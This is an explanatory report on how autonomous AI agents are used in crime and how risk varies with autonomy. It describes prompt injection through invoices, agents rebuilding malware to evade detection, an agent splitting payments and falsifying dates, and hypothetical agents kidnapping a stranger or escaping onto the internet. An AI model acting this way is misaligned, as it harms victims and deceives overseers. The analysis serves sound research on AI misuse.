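# Misuse of autonomous AI systems for crime, and how the risk changes with autonomy

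## What autonomy means and how AI systems become involved in crime

The misuse of autonomous AI systems for crime covers offences in which software carries out some of the steps. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with access to tools, so that they can plan and act towards a goal. Criminals use agents for break-ins, extortion and fraud. Outsiders also take over honest users' agents, and some agents break a law or a rule although nobody told them to. Much of the debate is about autonomy, meaning how much a system decides and does without a new human decision, and whether the danger grows with it.

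### What an agent is

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and note that leading companies still emphasise different features. OpenAI's definition focuses on systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define agents as software that can make context-specific plans in an environment that is not fully predictable. In practice, the systems that people now call agents have the same parts: a model, tools and a loop.

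Arranging a meeting is one of the tasks that Mitchell and colleagues list for products already on sale. When a user asks for an hour next week that suits four people, the model receives the request and a list of tools, such as a calendar search and an email account. It then produces text that calls for a calendar search. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model might then write an email to the one colleague whose calendar is private. The scaffolding returns the reply in the same way, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a confirmation or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. A chatbot built on the same model would have suggested wording for the email and left the rest to the user.

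### Two scales of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on five levels, adapted from earlier proposals, by how much the model controls what a program does. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the details.

| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on program flow | The human |
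| Router | Chooses between paths that a programmer wrote | The human over how functions work, the system over when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the values to pass to it | The human over what the functions do, the system over how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Controls repetition and whether the program continues | The human over which functions exist, the system over which to run, when and how |
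| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system |

At the bottom of this scale, the model writes the invitation and a person sends it. A router would sort each reply into yes or no and run one of two prewritten scripts. The meeting agent described above is a multi-step agent. It would reach the top level if it wrote and ran its own program to open a calendar that none of its tools could open. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises along this scale, and they want developers to stop short of the top level.

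Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the other side, with the user. For them autonomy is the extent to which an agent's design lets it run without user involvement. To show what they mean they keep the model, the tools, the computer and the request the same (the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and change only the user's role:

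- As an operator, the user plans and drives the work. The agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions.
- As a collaborator, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them at any time.
- As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and the findings while the agent does the work. There may be no way to seize the controls directly.
- As an approver, the user comes in only when the agent hits a blocker, such as a login page or a consequential action that needs a signature.
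- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

("Operator" has a different sense in discussions of crime, where it means the person who directs an agent in an offence.)

The two scales can give the same system very different ratings. The example agent in Feng and colleagues can execute code at all five levels, so it would sit at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale throughout, even in the version where the user makes every important decision. Mitchell and colleagues' scale describes the program, while Feng and colleagues' describes how the user and the agent work together. For crime, the user's role is the better guide to whether anyone had a chance to stop a particular act, and the program-flow scale is more useful for judging how far an agent could depart from what its programmers foresaw.

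### Capability and authority

Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability, which is what a system can do, whether or not it may act alone. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action, and that a mediocre agent can run with high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, built a procedure on this distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a manager's approval first. Reviewers rate an agent's capability on a five-step scale, and the rating sets the most autonomy the company may allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down the scale, and an agent whose risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level goes back for redesign. The company used the method on a data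 engineering agent it had already deployed, and deliberately kept the agent's autonomy below its capability rating. The risk depends largely on whether somebody can undo an action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's change to a software repository, which a person can reverse, with commands to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can reverse.

Their levels of allowed autonomy still combine how closely people supervise an agent with how wide an area it works in. The second is closer to authority, meaning the accounts, data and money an agent has permission to use and the actions it has permission to take. One agent may be free to spend petty cash without approval, while another has access to all of an organization's money but needs a person to approve every transfer.

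A single number for autonomy leaves out a good deal about an agent. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator. A second agent might spend six hours searching the web and drafting a report, and a third might make one bank transfer in a few seconds. If none of them stops to ask a person, all three have the same high autonomy. But they differ in how long they work, what actions they can take and what permissions they have, and only the third can empty a bank account. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions for comparing agents, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intent over time.

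Autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a standby user until it passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needs determines its level. But passing without help shows only that the agent can work alone, which is roughly what an ordinary capability benchmark measures. It doesn't show whether the agent's designers let it work alone in real use. The result also depends on the tasks. The same agent could be rated fully autonomous on short errands but need a collaborator on long ones. Evaluating a claim that "more autonomous" agents do more harm therefore requires asking what exactly increased.

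### Three routes to crime

An AI agent can become involved in crime in three ways. In directed misuse, a person deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. In capture, an outsider takes control of someone else's agent or access to a model. In unordered wrongdoing, an agent breaks a law or rule while pursuing a lawful goal, although nobody asked it to.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks them against orders and sends payments of up to 10,000 euros each from one bank account. The account and the payment limit define its authority. Its autonomy depends mainly on whether there is an approval step, where it must wait for a person, here the bookkeeper, to confirm a payment.

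Directed misuse begins with a dishonest person, as when the bookkeeper invents a supplier and instructs the agent to pay it every month. An approval step wouldn't prevent this, because the bookkeeper approves the payments. The company would need a second person to review them, or a check on new suppliers. A fraudster outside the company who uses his own agent to send false invoices can commit fraud even more easily, because he can run the agent without any approval steps.

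In capture, the bookkeeper is honest and the criminal is an outsider. In one form, called prompt injection, the outsider sends an invoice that contains hidden text, and the agent follows that text as if the company had given the order. Lassiter and Bent illustrate it with an instruction to move $5,000 from the user's checking account into another one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent sends out confidential information, which the attacker then uses to damage the victim's finances or reputation and to pick further targets. Because the bookkeeper is honest, the approval step can work, provided that the bookkeeper reads what is on the screen. Feng and colleagues worry that people who approve things all day will start to do so without checking. The ceiling also helps, since it limits the loss from any one bad payment. A thief can also bypass the payments agent and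 steal the company's API key, the secret code that gives its programs paid access to the model. The thief can then use the model to run his own agent at the company's expense.

An agent can also do wrong when nobody has ordered it to. Suppose the finance director tells the agent to pay every supplier on time this quarter. An invoice for 14,000 euros falls due that evening, above the ceiling for a single payment, and the agent splits it into two payments of 7,000, which breaks the company's rule. If the agent also enters a false date in the books to hide an invoice it missed, it may have done something the law forbids. The director wanted neither the split payment nor the false date. Whether an approval step would catch the split payment depends on whether the bookkeeper sees the two halves side by side.

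One case can involve more than one route, as when a criminal uses his own agent to take over other people's agents. It still helps to distinguish the routes, because the same change in autonomy affects each differently. For example, removing the approval step exposes the company to hidden instructions and to an agent's own bad shortcuts, but it makes almost no difference to a dishonest bookkeeper.

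### Early forecasts

Worry about machines and crime is older than language models. *The Coming Robot Crime Wave* (Sharkey, Goodman and Ross, 2010), which was about physical robots, drew on crime science to argue that offences follow temptation and opportunity, and that cheap parts would soon supply plenty of both. Robots cost 80 percent less to build than twenty years before, a disposable "crimebot" did not have to meet any safety standard, and seizing one would not mean catching its owner. The paper predicted that criminals would build robots and hijack other people's, which are early forms of directed misuse and capture. It set aside machines with a will of their own as a favourite of science fiction.

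Sharkey and colleagues' best evidence came from the drug trade. In 2010 a US court imprisoned three men for building and selling remote-controlled submarines, up to 40 feet long, that could carry 1,800 kilograms of cocaine for 1,000 miles. Sharkey and colleagues worried more about future vessels that could evade patrols by themselves and destroy the evidence if caught. They put the crime wave they predicted ten years away, "or 20 or more".

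Sixteen years later, the forecast looks about right on remote control but premature on autonomy. Europol, the EU's police agency, says organised crime began to use unmanned systems in every domain in 2022 and warns that such systems are becoming more autonomous, according to Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*. But people still operate them, and Europol found drone pilots selling their services online, as the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* reported. Europol's scenarios for 2035 include drone swarms, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*. At sea, the Colombian navy announced its first seizure of an uncrewed drug vessel in July 2025. The boat had a satellite internet antenna but no cocaine, and the navy thought it was on a trial run, according to CBS News' *Drone "narco sub,"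 equipped with Starlink antenna, seized for the first time*. Naval News' *Colombian Navy captures unmanned narco submarine in Caribbean Sea* describes a design for remote operation, "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which leaves unclear how much of the steering the software would have done. Smugglers also still use crewed vessels. Portuguese authorities detained four crew members on a vessel carrying nearly nine tons of cocaine near the Azores, according to Small Wars Journal's *Narco Sub Seized Near Azores with £520m of Cocaine* (2026), and in November 2026 the French navy stopped a suspected drug vessel with a crew of two, according to The Straits Times' *France’s navy intercepts semi-submersible suspected of drug trafficking* (2026). None of these reports documents a criminal craft that finished a job with nobody steering, but successful runs would leave no seizure to report, a problem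 that Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2010.

By then the forecasts had moved from robots to software. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, enable new ones, and make the typical attack better targeted and harder to trace. In *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2020), a review of the academic literature, Thomas King and colleagues took seriously the possibility that the 2010 article had set aside. One of their examples was a simulated trading program that learned by trial and error to place fake orders, a form of market manipulation.

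Europol went further in a March 2025 report quoted by SpaceDaily, suggesting that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". How the robot forecast has fared is a reason to be careful about predicting when this might happen, because criminals took up remote control years before there was much sign of machines that worked alone.

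## The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Europol's warning about entirely AI-controlled criminal networks rests on a common idea, that machines become more dangerous as they need people less. Mitchell and colleagues make a detailed case for it, although they write about AI agents in general and mention crime only in passing. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its users and developers decide less of what it does.
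2. The less they decide, the more ways the agent has to cause harm that nobody foresaw or could stop.
3. So the risks to people rise with autonomy.
4. An agent that can write and run its own code may be able to override the limits that people set.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for this.
6. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

The last step is a policy recommendation, and someone could reject it while accepting the earlier claim that risk rises with autonomy. For crime, the earlier claim matters most.

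### How Mitchell and colleagues reach the claim

Mitchell and colleagues used research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles to collect statements about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they might bring. They grouped the recurring selling points and worries under 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. Then they considered, without running an experiment, how moving an agent up their five-level scale would affect each value.

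They found three patterns. Inherent risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy, so a model that produces falsehoods will do so with or without tools. In countervailing relationships, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For instance, an agent that handles a whole workflow saves its user time, but tracing a mistake through many steps can take up the time saved. Amplified risks grow with autonomy, as when an agent with access to more of someone's accounts has more private information to leak. A value can fit more than one pattern, as accuracy does by being both inherent and amplified. A person can check a false sentence from a chatbot, whereas an agent might choose the wrong tool because of the same error and base its next several steps on the result.

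The safety argument is mostly that an agent's actions can do damage in combination even when each one is harmless. Giving an agent more freedom produces more situations that developers did not foresee when they wrote its guardrails. An agent that works through a screen, as a person does, can also delete files, impersonate its user on social media or spend money from a stored credit card without setting off an alarm.

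Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can limit security risks at the four lower levels of autonomy because they control the code that an agent can use. They can block it from communicating with outsiders, for example. At the highest level, an agent can write and run new code, which can create breaches its developers did not foresee. Criminals who took control of an agent could also use it for large-scale automated attacks.

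This argument seems right but incomplete, because it leaves out how much authority the agent has. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Such an agent would need only a payment tool, which puts it only in the middle of their autonomy scale.

Mitchell and colleagues answer two opposing views. The first is that agents don't need to be graded by autonomy, and most research and marketing doesn't grade them. They reply that the lack of grading has confused people about what an agent is, and that levels make it possible to single out full autonomy as the main problem. Supporters of the second view want fully autonomous agents, either to learn about human intelligence or to offset human error and irrationality. Some also hope for an artificial general intelligence that would help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues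 reply that people should keep some control even over a system like that. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Neither group disputes that risk rises with autonomy, so Mitchell and colleagues don't have to defend that central claim against a serious challenge.

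Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, cite the claim and add 12 arguments of their own, but they define full autonomy differently, as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues would call an agent fully autonomous if it writes code to carry out somebody's order, but Adewumi and colleagues would not. Criminals have little use for a machine with its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues also think that weapons one level of autonomy lower could threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them, which suggests that what a system can destroy matters at least as much as how autonomous it is.

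### Whether the argument applies to criminals

Mitchell and colleagues' argument works well for honest users, such as the company with the payments agent, who may come to regret giving up control. It fits crime less well, because a criminal gives up control on purpose and most of the risk falls on a victim who never had any. For directed misuse, some of the same reasoning suggests that autonomy could reduce harm. If an agent chooses the wrong tool halfway through a fraud, the mistake may save the victim. The false missile alarm is a good reason to require a person's approval before a machine does something irreversible, but only if that person might refuse.

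Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an AI agent's performance is less limited by its user's expertise when there is no person in the loop. When a person has to guide the system, the results depend partly on what that person knows. More capable agents could therefore be "a large impact multiplier" for people who want to cause harm, because untrained people could start complex jobs that now take a lot of human skill and time. Chan and colleagues presented this as a possibility, at a time when agents still struggled with some simple tasks.

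Posts on criminal forums give little sign of this happening to beginners. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and closely analysed 3,202 threads. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with scripts other people had already made. The tools mostly saved time for people who could already program. The main analysis ended in January 2026, but Hughes and colleagues also looked at later posts. By then, forum members were adopting Anthropic's Claude in large numbers for ordinary programming, while beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools. The agents people discussed mostly did dull administrative work or ran bots.

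This is evidence against a rush of newly skilled beginners, but it is a weak test of Chan and colleagues' claim, which is about agents that don't need guidance from a person. Most of these forum members were using chatbots and coding assistants, which do need it. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that people who use the tools well may have reasons not to post about it, and that more professional groups may be doing things the forums don't show.

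Capability and autonomy usually rise together, so it is also hard to tell which one increases the risk. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) treat them as a pair in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* when they warn that AI could amplify malicious use, which is reasonable in a warning. But if an agent from 2026 does more damage than a chatbot from 2023, the comparison can't show whether greater skill or fewer approval steps caused the difference. To find out, researchers would have to keep the model, tools and targets the same and change only how often a person steps in. Mitchell and colleagues' conceptual analysis can't settle this, because they give the direction in which they expect each risk to move but not the size, and even some of the directions are uncertain. For example, they say in the main text that autonomy might make outcomes either fairer or less fair, but list equity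 as a rising risk in a detailed appendix table.

Autonomy can also cause problems for criminals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics of delegation to AI agents. People who delegate a task often don't know exactly what is being done, have to decide how much discretion to allow, and can't be sure of loyalty. Kolt's example is a user who orders an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The order leaves unclear whether the agent has to report back and which methods the user has implicitly ruled out. A fraudster who gives an order like that faces the same problems, and has little legal recourse if the agent contacts the wrong person or leaves a record that leads to the fraudster.

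*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers the view that attackers will avoid unreliable agents because break-ins often require stealth and discipline. It replies that many successful tools, such as phishing kits, were unreliable at first and still paid off at scale. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. That holds as long as failed attempts have no other consequences, but the loss is much greater if one alerts the victim or the police.

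An agent's mistakes can also hurt people the criminal never meant to harm. In one imagined case from the debate about AI risk, a group wants to blackmail a government and tells an agent to present a plan before acting on it. The agent chooses kidnapping and, before presenting the plan, tests it on a stranger, telling the people it hires that the abduction is a surprise party. The group then rejects the plan as too risky and erases the logs, leaving the stranger locked in a room that nobody knows about. The approval step came too late to prevent the abduction. This is directed misuse, because the group set out to commit a crime, and also unordered wrongdoing, because nobody asked for this abduction.

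The same set of cases includes a financial firm's trading system whose only instruction is to trade with the money it has been given. It profits from customers' orders and inside information, and the people who review its trades look only for obvious violations. In another case, testers ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself, and it escapes onto the internet. In the last, a system's builders tell it to choose its own goals, and they gradually lose track of what it is doing. Each system is following an instruction. The cases are fictional and can't show how likely such events are, but they make it hard to treat misuse and loss of control as separate problems. Bengio and colleagues describe the same overlap, warning that malicious people could give an autonomous system harmful goals.

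### A simple model of criminal labour

Autonomy would most obviously help criminals by saving them time. Carlini and colleagues argue that the cost of human effort has forced attackers to choose between targeting many people crudely and targeting a few carefully. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to build than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers mostly leave the small program alone. Cheap automated labour could make both attacks on small programs and tailored attacks worthwhile.

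A similar calculation in hours shows how much each human task matters. Let *S* be the number of successful crimes in a year:

*S* = *T* / (*h*/*p* + *c*)

Here *T* is the number of hours the operator works in a year, *h* is the human hours each attempt takes, *p* is the chance an attempt succeeds, and *c* is the human hours needed to collect the money from each success. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the operator needs ten attempts on average for each success. Each success therefore takes an average of *h*/*p* + *c* human hours.

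The numbers below are invented. The operator works 2,000 hours a year, which is roughly a full-time job.

| Who does the work | *h* | *p* | *c* | Hours per success | Attempts per year | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 40 | 0.3 | 20 | 153 | 43 | 13 |
| Agent breaks in, operator collects | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 500 | 50 |
| Agent breaks in and does most of the collecting | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 22 | 909 | 91 |

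In this example, the agent's break-in attempts succeed only a third as often as the operator's, yet the number of crimes almost quadruples. The agent's success rate would have to fall to 1.5% before the operator could commit as many crimes by hand. An agent too unreliable for a bank to use may therefore still be good enough for a criminal.

But the operator in the second row spends half their time collecting money, and a better break-in agent can't reduce that time. Even if break-ins took no human time, the operator could collect only 100 times a year, because each collection takes 20 hours and they work 2,000 hours a year. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the remaining parts take up all the time. To collect more than 100 times a year, the operator has to automate the collecting too.

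Collecting the money may be the harder part to automate. Hughes and colleagues describe the boring work of administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) makes the same point by citing research on spam by Levchenko and colleagues, who found that a handful of banks processed the great majority of purchases from spam advertisements. Spammers could replace a website much more easily than a bank. Criminals can get accounts and web traffic cheaply and in bulk, but ways of receiving money come with identity checks.

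*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes a threshold that OpenAI set in 2025 for a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The threshold's examples are automated attacks and the discovery of software flaws. A model could meet that description even if moving the stolen money remained slow work for a thief.

The same formula can separate the effect of capability from that of autonomy. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain in which every required phase must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each phase. In a chain of ten steps, an agent that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts, close to the figure in the table. At 90% per step, it would succeed in about 35%. This improvement makes much more difference when little human work remains. It raises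 the yearly total from about 50 to 78 for an operator who still spends 20 hours collecting from each victim, and from about 91 to 259 for one who spends only two.

The greatest possible autonomy isn't always the best choice for a criminal. Suppose the operator in the second row spends two more hours supervising each attempt, and this raises the success rate from 10% to 30%. The number of crimes rises from 50 to 60, even though the operation is less autonomous. In this model, added supervision leads to more crimes whenever it increases the success rate by a larger proportion than it increases the hours per attempt.

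*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a much fuller model, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. When the model was applied to nine kinds of attack, expected harm rose in seven of them with the best AI of late 2025. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver of the change, whereas the labour formula suggests the opposite. The reasons given for the low figures for attempts included a greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure, neither of which appears in the formula.

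These figures are estimates, and most came from a language model role-playing as different security experts. When nine human experts assessed one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a smaller business, they expected far larger increases in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Expected harm fell in two other scenarios, partly because the language model's answers suggested that AI tools would hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how the language model expressed its uncertainty.

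### Limits that remain without human labour

If an agent needed no human time for either the attempt or the collecting, the formula's denominator would be zero. Something other than the operator's working hours would then have to set the limit.

Criminals may run short of victims. Some of the romance scammers in Hughes and colleagues' material complained that people had become more suspicious or were already getting their romance from chatbots. As a market becomes crowded, each success brings in less money, which pushes criminals to automate further and crowd it more. But cheaper attacks also widen the pool of victims. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a research prototype that uses a language model to run an extortion attack, points out that smaller victims become worth attacking when there are no skilled staff to pay.

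Computing costs are another limit, though probably a weak one for simple attacks. The prototype cost about $0.70 per complete run at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. If one run in ten succeeded, a rate chosen only for illustration, each success would cost $7 in computing, and any payment above that would cover it. Attacks that require a lot of reading cost more. Carlini and colleagues had language models search about half a million emails from the energy company Enron for secrets such as passwords. The search cost between $60 and $100 with the cheapest models, compared with $1.50 for a conventional tool, although the language model found about twice as many passwords. Carlini and colleagues expect such costs to keep falling.

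The effect of detection is harder to predict because it depends on how investigators find people. If, again with invented numbers, every attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of leading the police to the operator, the operator will make 500 attempts on average before being found. Working by hand, the operator needs more than eleven years to make 500 attempts, and 150 succeed. With an agent doing the break-ins, 500 attempts take one year and 50 succeed. If the agent also does most of the collecting, the attempts take under seven months and 50 still succeed. Using an agent therefore leads to faster but fewer successful crimes, because more of the attempts fail.

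Now suppose that an investigation takes two years regardless of the number of attempts. An operator working by hand commits about 26 crimes before the police arrive. An operator whose agent does the break-ins commits 100, and one whose agent also does the collecting commits about 182. Greater autonomy therefore helps the operator most against slow investigations and much less against defences that react to each attempt. Some criminals already limit their automation because of such defences. Hughes and colleagues found forum members who introduced automation slowly and kept doing much of the work by hand so that platforms wouldn't ban their accounts.

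## Break-ins and extortion carried out by agents

Attackers who break in for money usually choose a target, find a way in, move through the network, take data and demand payment. Ransomware groups also encrypt the victim's files so that they can charge for unlocking them. Spies follow the same steps but stop once they have the data.

Some of these stages suit an agent better than others. Choosing a target involves searching in bulk for organisations with weak defences and deciding which are worth attacking. Intruders often get in with a stolen password, which rarely leads directly to anything valuable. They then look for more passwords and try them on other machines until one gives them an administrator's powers, which security researchers call privileged access. This work suits a model running in a loop because it consists of many small attempts, and the victim's computers usually show at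 once whether each one worked. A ransom demand is less suited to this approach because it goes to a person, who may take days to answer, try to bargain or call the police.

Almost all the evidence about real cases comes from AI developers, security companies and government agencies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see what attackers asked for and what the agent did, but has a less complete view of what happened to the victims. It chose the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) because they were notable and novel, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. Such cases can show that criminals have handed a particular stage of a crime to an agent, but not how often this happens. Attackers commonly lied to the models about their work, usually calling it authorised security testing.

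### Extortion with a coding agent

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code can run commands on a computer, and it consults a file of standing instructions as it works. The criminal filled this file with preferred attack methods and rules for ranking targets. In a simulated session summary published by Anthropic, the criminal had also disabled confirmations, a kind of approval step.

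The agent took part in every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and sorted the promising ones by country and technology. During break-ins it identified important servers, extracted passwords, and devised new ways to evade security software when its first attempts failed. It then organised the stolen material, which included bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents.

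In the final stage, the agent used the victims' own financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that quoted exact financial figures and made threats based on the regulations in each victim's industry. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The agent also suggested other ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing people whose details it contained.

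How closely the operator supervised the agent is less clear. Anthropic says the agent made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks and what to steal. But it also says the agent gave real-time assistance during live break-ins, which suggests that a person was present for much of the work. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the operator was probably closer to a consultant, who gives directions while the agent works, than to an observer with an off-switch.

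In the labour model, an operator whose agent only broke into networks still spent 20 hours collecting from each victim. Here the agent also did some of the collecting, by reading victims' accounts and writing tailored threats, which would take a person some time. The actual harm Anthropic documents is stolen data, and it doesn't report that the agent negotiated with anyone or that any victim paid. Anthropic also claims that one operator with AI can have the impact of a criminal team, but it doesn't estimate how many organisations this operator could have attacked without AI.

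### Espionage with a handful of human decisions

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a much larger operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.) The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

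People made the main decisions, and the agent did everything in between. Helixar, a security vendor that appears to be describing the same campaign, counts an average of four to six human decision points per operation. People chose the target and the strategy for getting in, decided which data to take first, reviewed the output and decided when to leave.

The percentage is hard to interpret. If it refers to working hours, the people could have run five to ten times as many operations as they could by hand. If it counts commands, it may exaggerate the agent's importance, because an agent can issue hundreds of trivial commands while a person makes one decision about whom to attack. Either way, it measures how much work the group delegated and doesn't show how much control the group gave up.

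The agent also hallucinated, misinterpreted context and sometimes made poor decisions, and people had to step in to correct it, according to the consultancy Control Risks. These errors limited the damage. Control Risks expects the problem to be temporary, which is plausible given how quickly models have improved since then. Some of the human involvement in 2025 made up for the model's unreliability, so it might disappear with a better model.

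The research firm Forrester concludes in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that the campaign "wasn't quite autonomous nor fully agentic", although it made extensive use of agents and needed very little human effort. Forrester also wanted Anthropic to map the attack to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to make it easier to compare with other intrusions. Anthropic did use the catalogue in a later study of 832 accounts it had banned. Forrester still considered the disclosure important because only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. Outsiders can't easily check the 80 to 90% figure for the same reason.

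### Automated espionage and data theft in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so attackers didn't need the most capable models.

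One of the groups, GTG-20006, spied on Ukrainian and European governments and on people connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* states that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count also includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. The confirmed thefts include more than 300,000 national identity records, which the group took from a North African government technology authority.

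Agents helped at all four stages of the spying. They researched targets, set up the websites and servers for deceptive emails, ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also maintained the group's malware. When a security product detected one of the programs, agents modified and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it.

That last loop could make detection less useful to defenders. Attackers used to lose time when a company learned to recognise a malicious program, because somebody had to write a new version. If an agent rewrites the program straight away, they lose much less. Anthropic says only that this lets attackers outpace defenders "at least in theory", and it doesn't measure how often the rebuilt programs went unnoticed on victims' machines.

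The group's people were more involved in some parts of the operation than in others, and assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole operation would hide this difference. In the email campaigns, they mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. Inside victims' networks, the agent ran commands and collected passwords "under the actor's direction".

The September report also covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. Most of their intrusions began with exposed passwords or access codes. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access codes that developers had left inside. Much of this was ordinary automated searching, which doesn't need a language model. The agents were more useful once the operators were inside an unfamiliar system and wanted to know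 what it contained.

The operators typically gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it explore, write programs and try again until it finished. Anthropic notes that the operators often didn't understand the victim's systems themselves. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work." In another case, an attacker used one stolen access code to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Some affiliates also used API keys stolen from victims to run their attacks.

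The extortion looks much more traditional. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, the operators put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. Affiliates also sold stolen data and access, and one claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies he was also extorting. Anthropic doesn't describe an agent bargaining with a victim in any of these cases. The operators also made human mistakes, and one operator exposed the address of his own server.

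A third group, GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking members included two undergraduates, divided the work differently. Its agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. The members built the system and read its results, becoming more involved once it had found a way into a network. Inside the network, an agent again did much of the searching and copying.

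### Ransomware with people at both ends

Members of the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware broke into each network and released the ransomware themselves, but used AI agents for the steps in between. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes files left by the group's use of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, which the security company Sophos recovered in late August 2026. After breaking in, the group gave the agents login details, a target and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further input.

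The agents gained control of the central account system in some networks, and the group later named three of those victims on its leak site. This is stronger evidence than chat logs alone, because it connects the agents' work to organisations that the criminals went on to extort. It doesn't show what the agents contributed to the outcome, since ransomware groups had carried out the same steps by hand for years.

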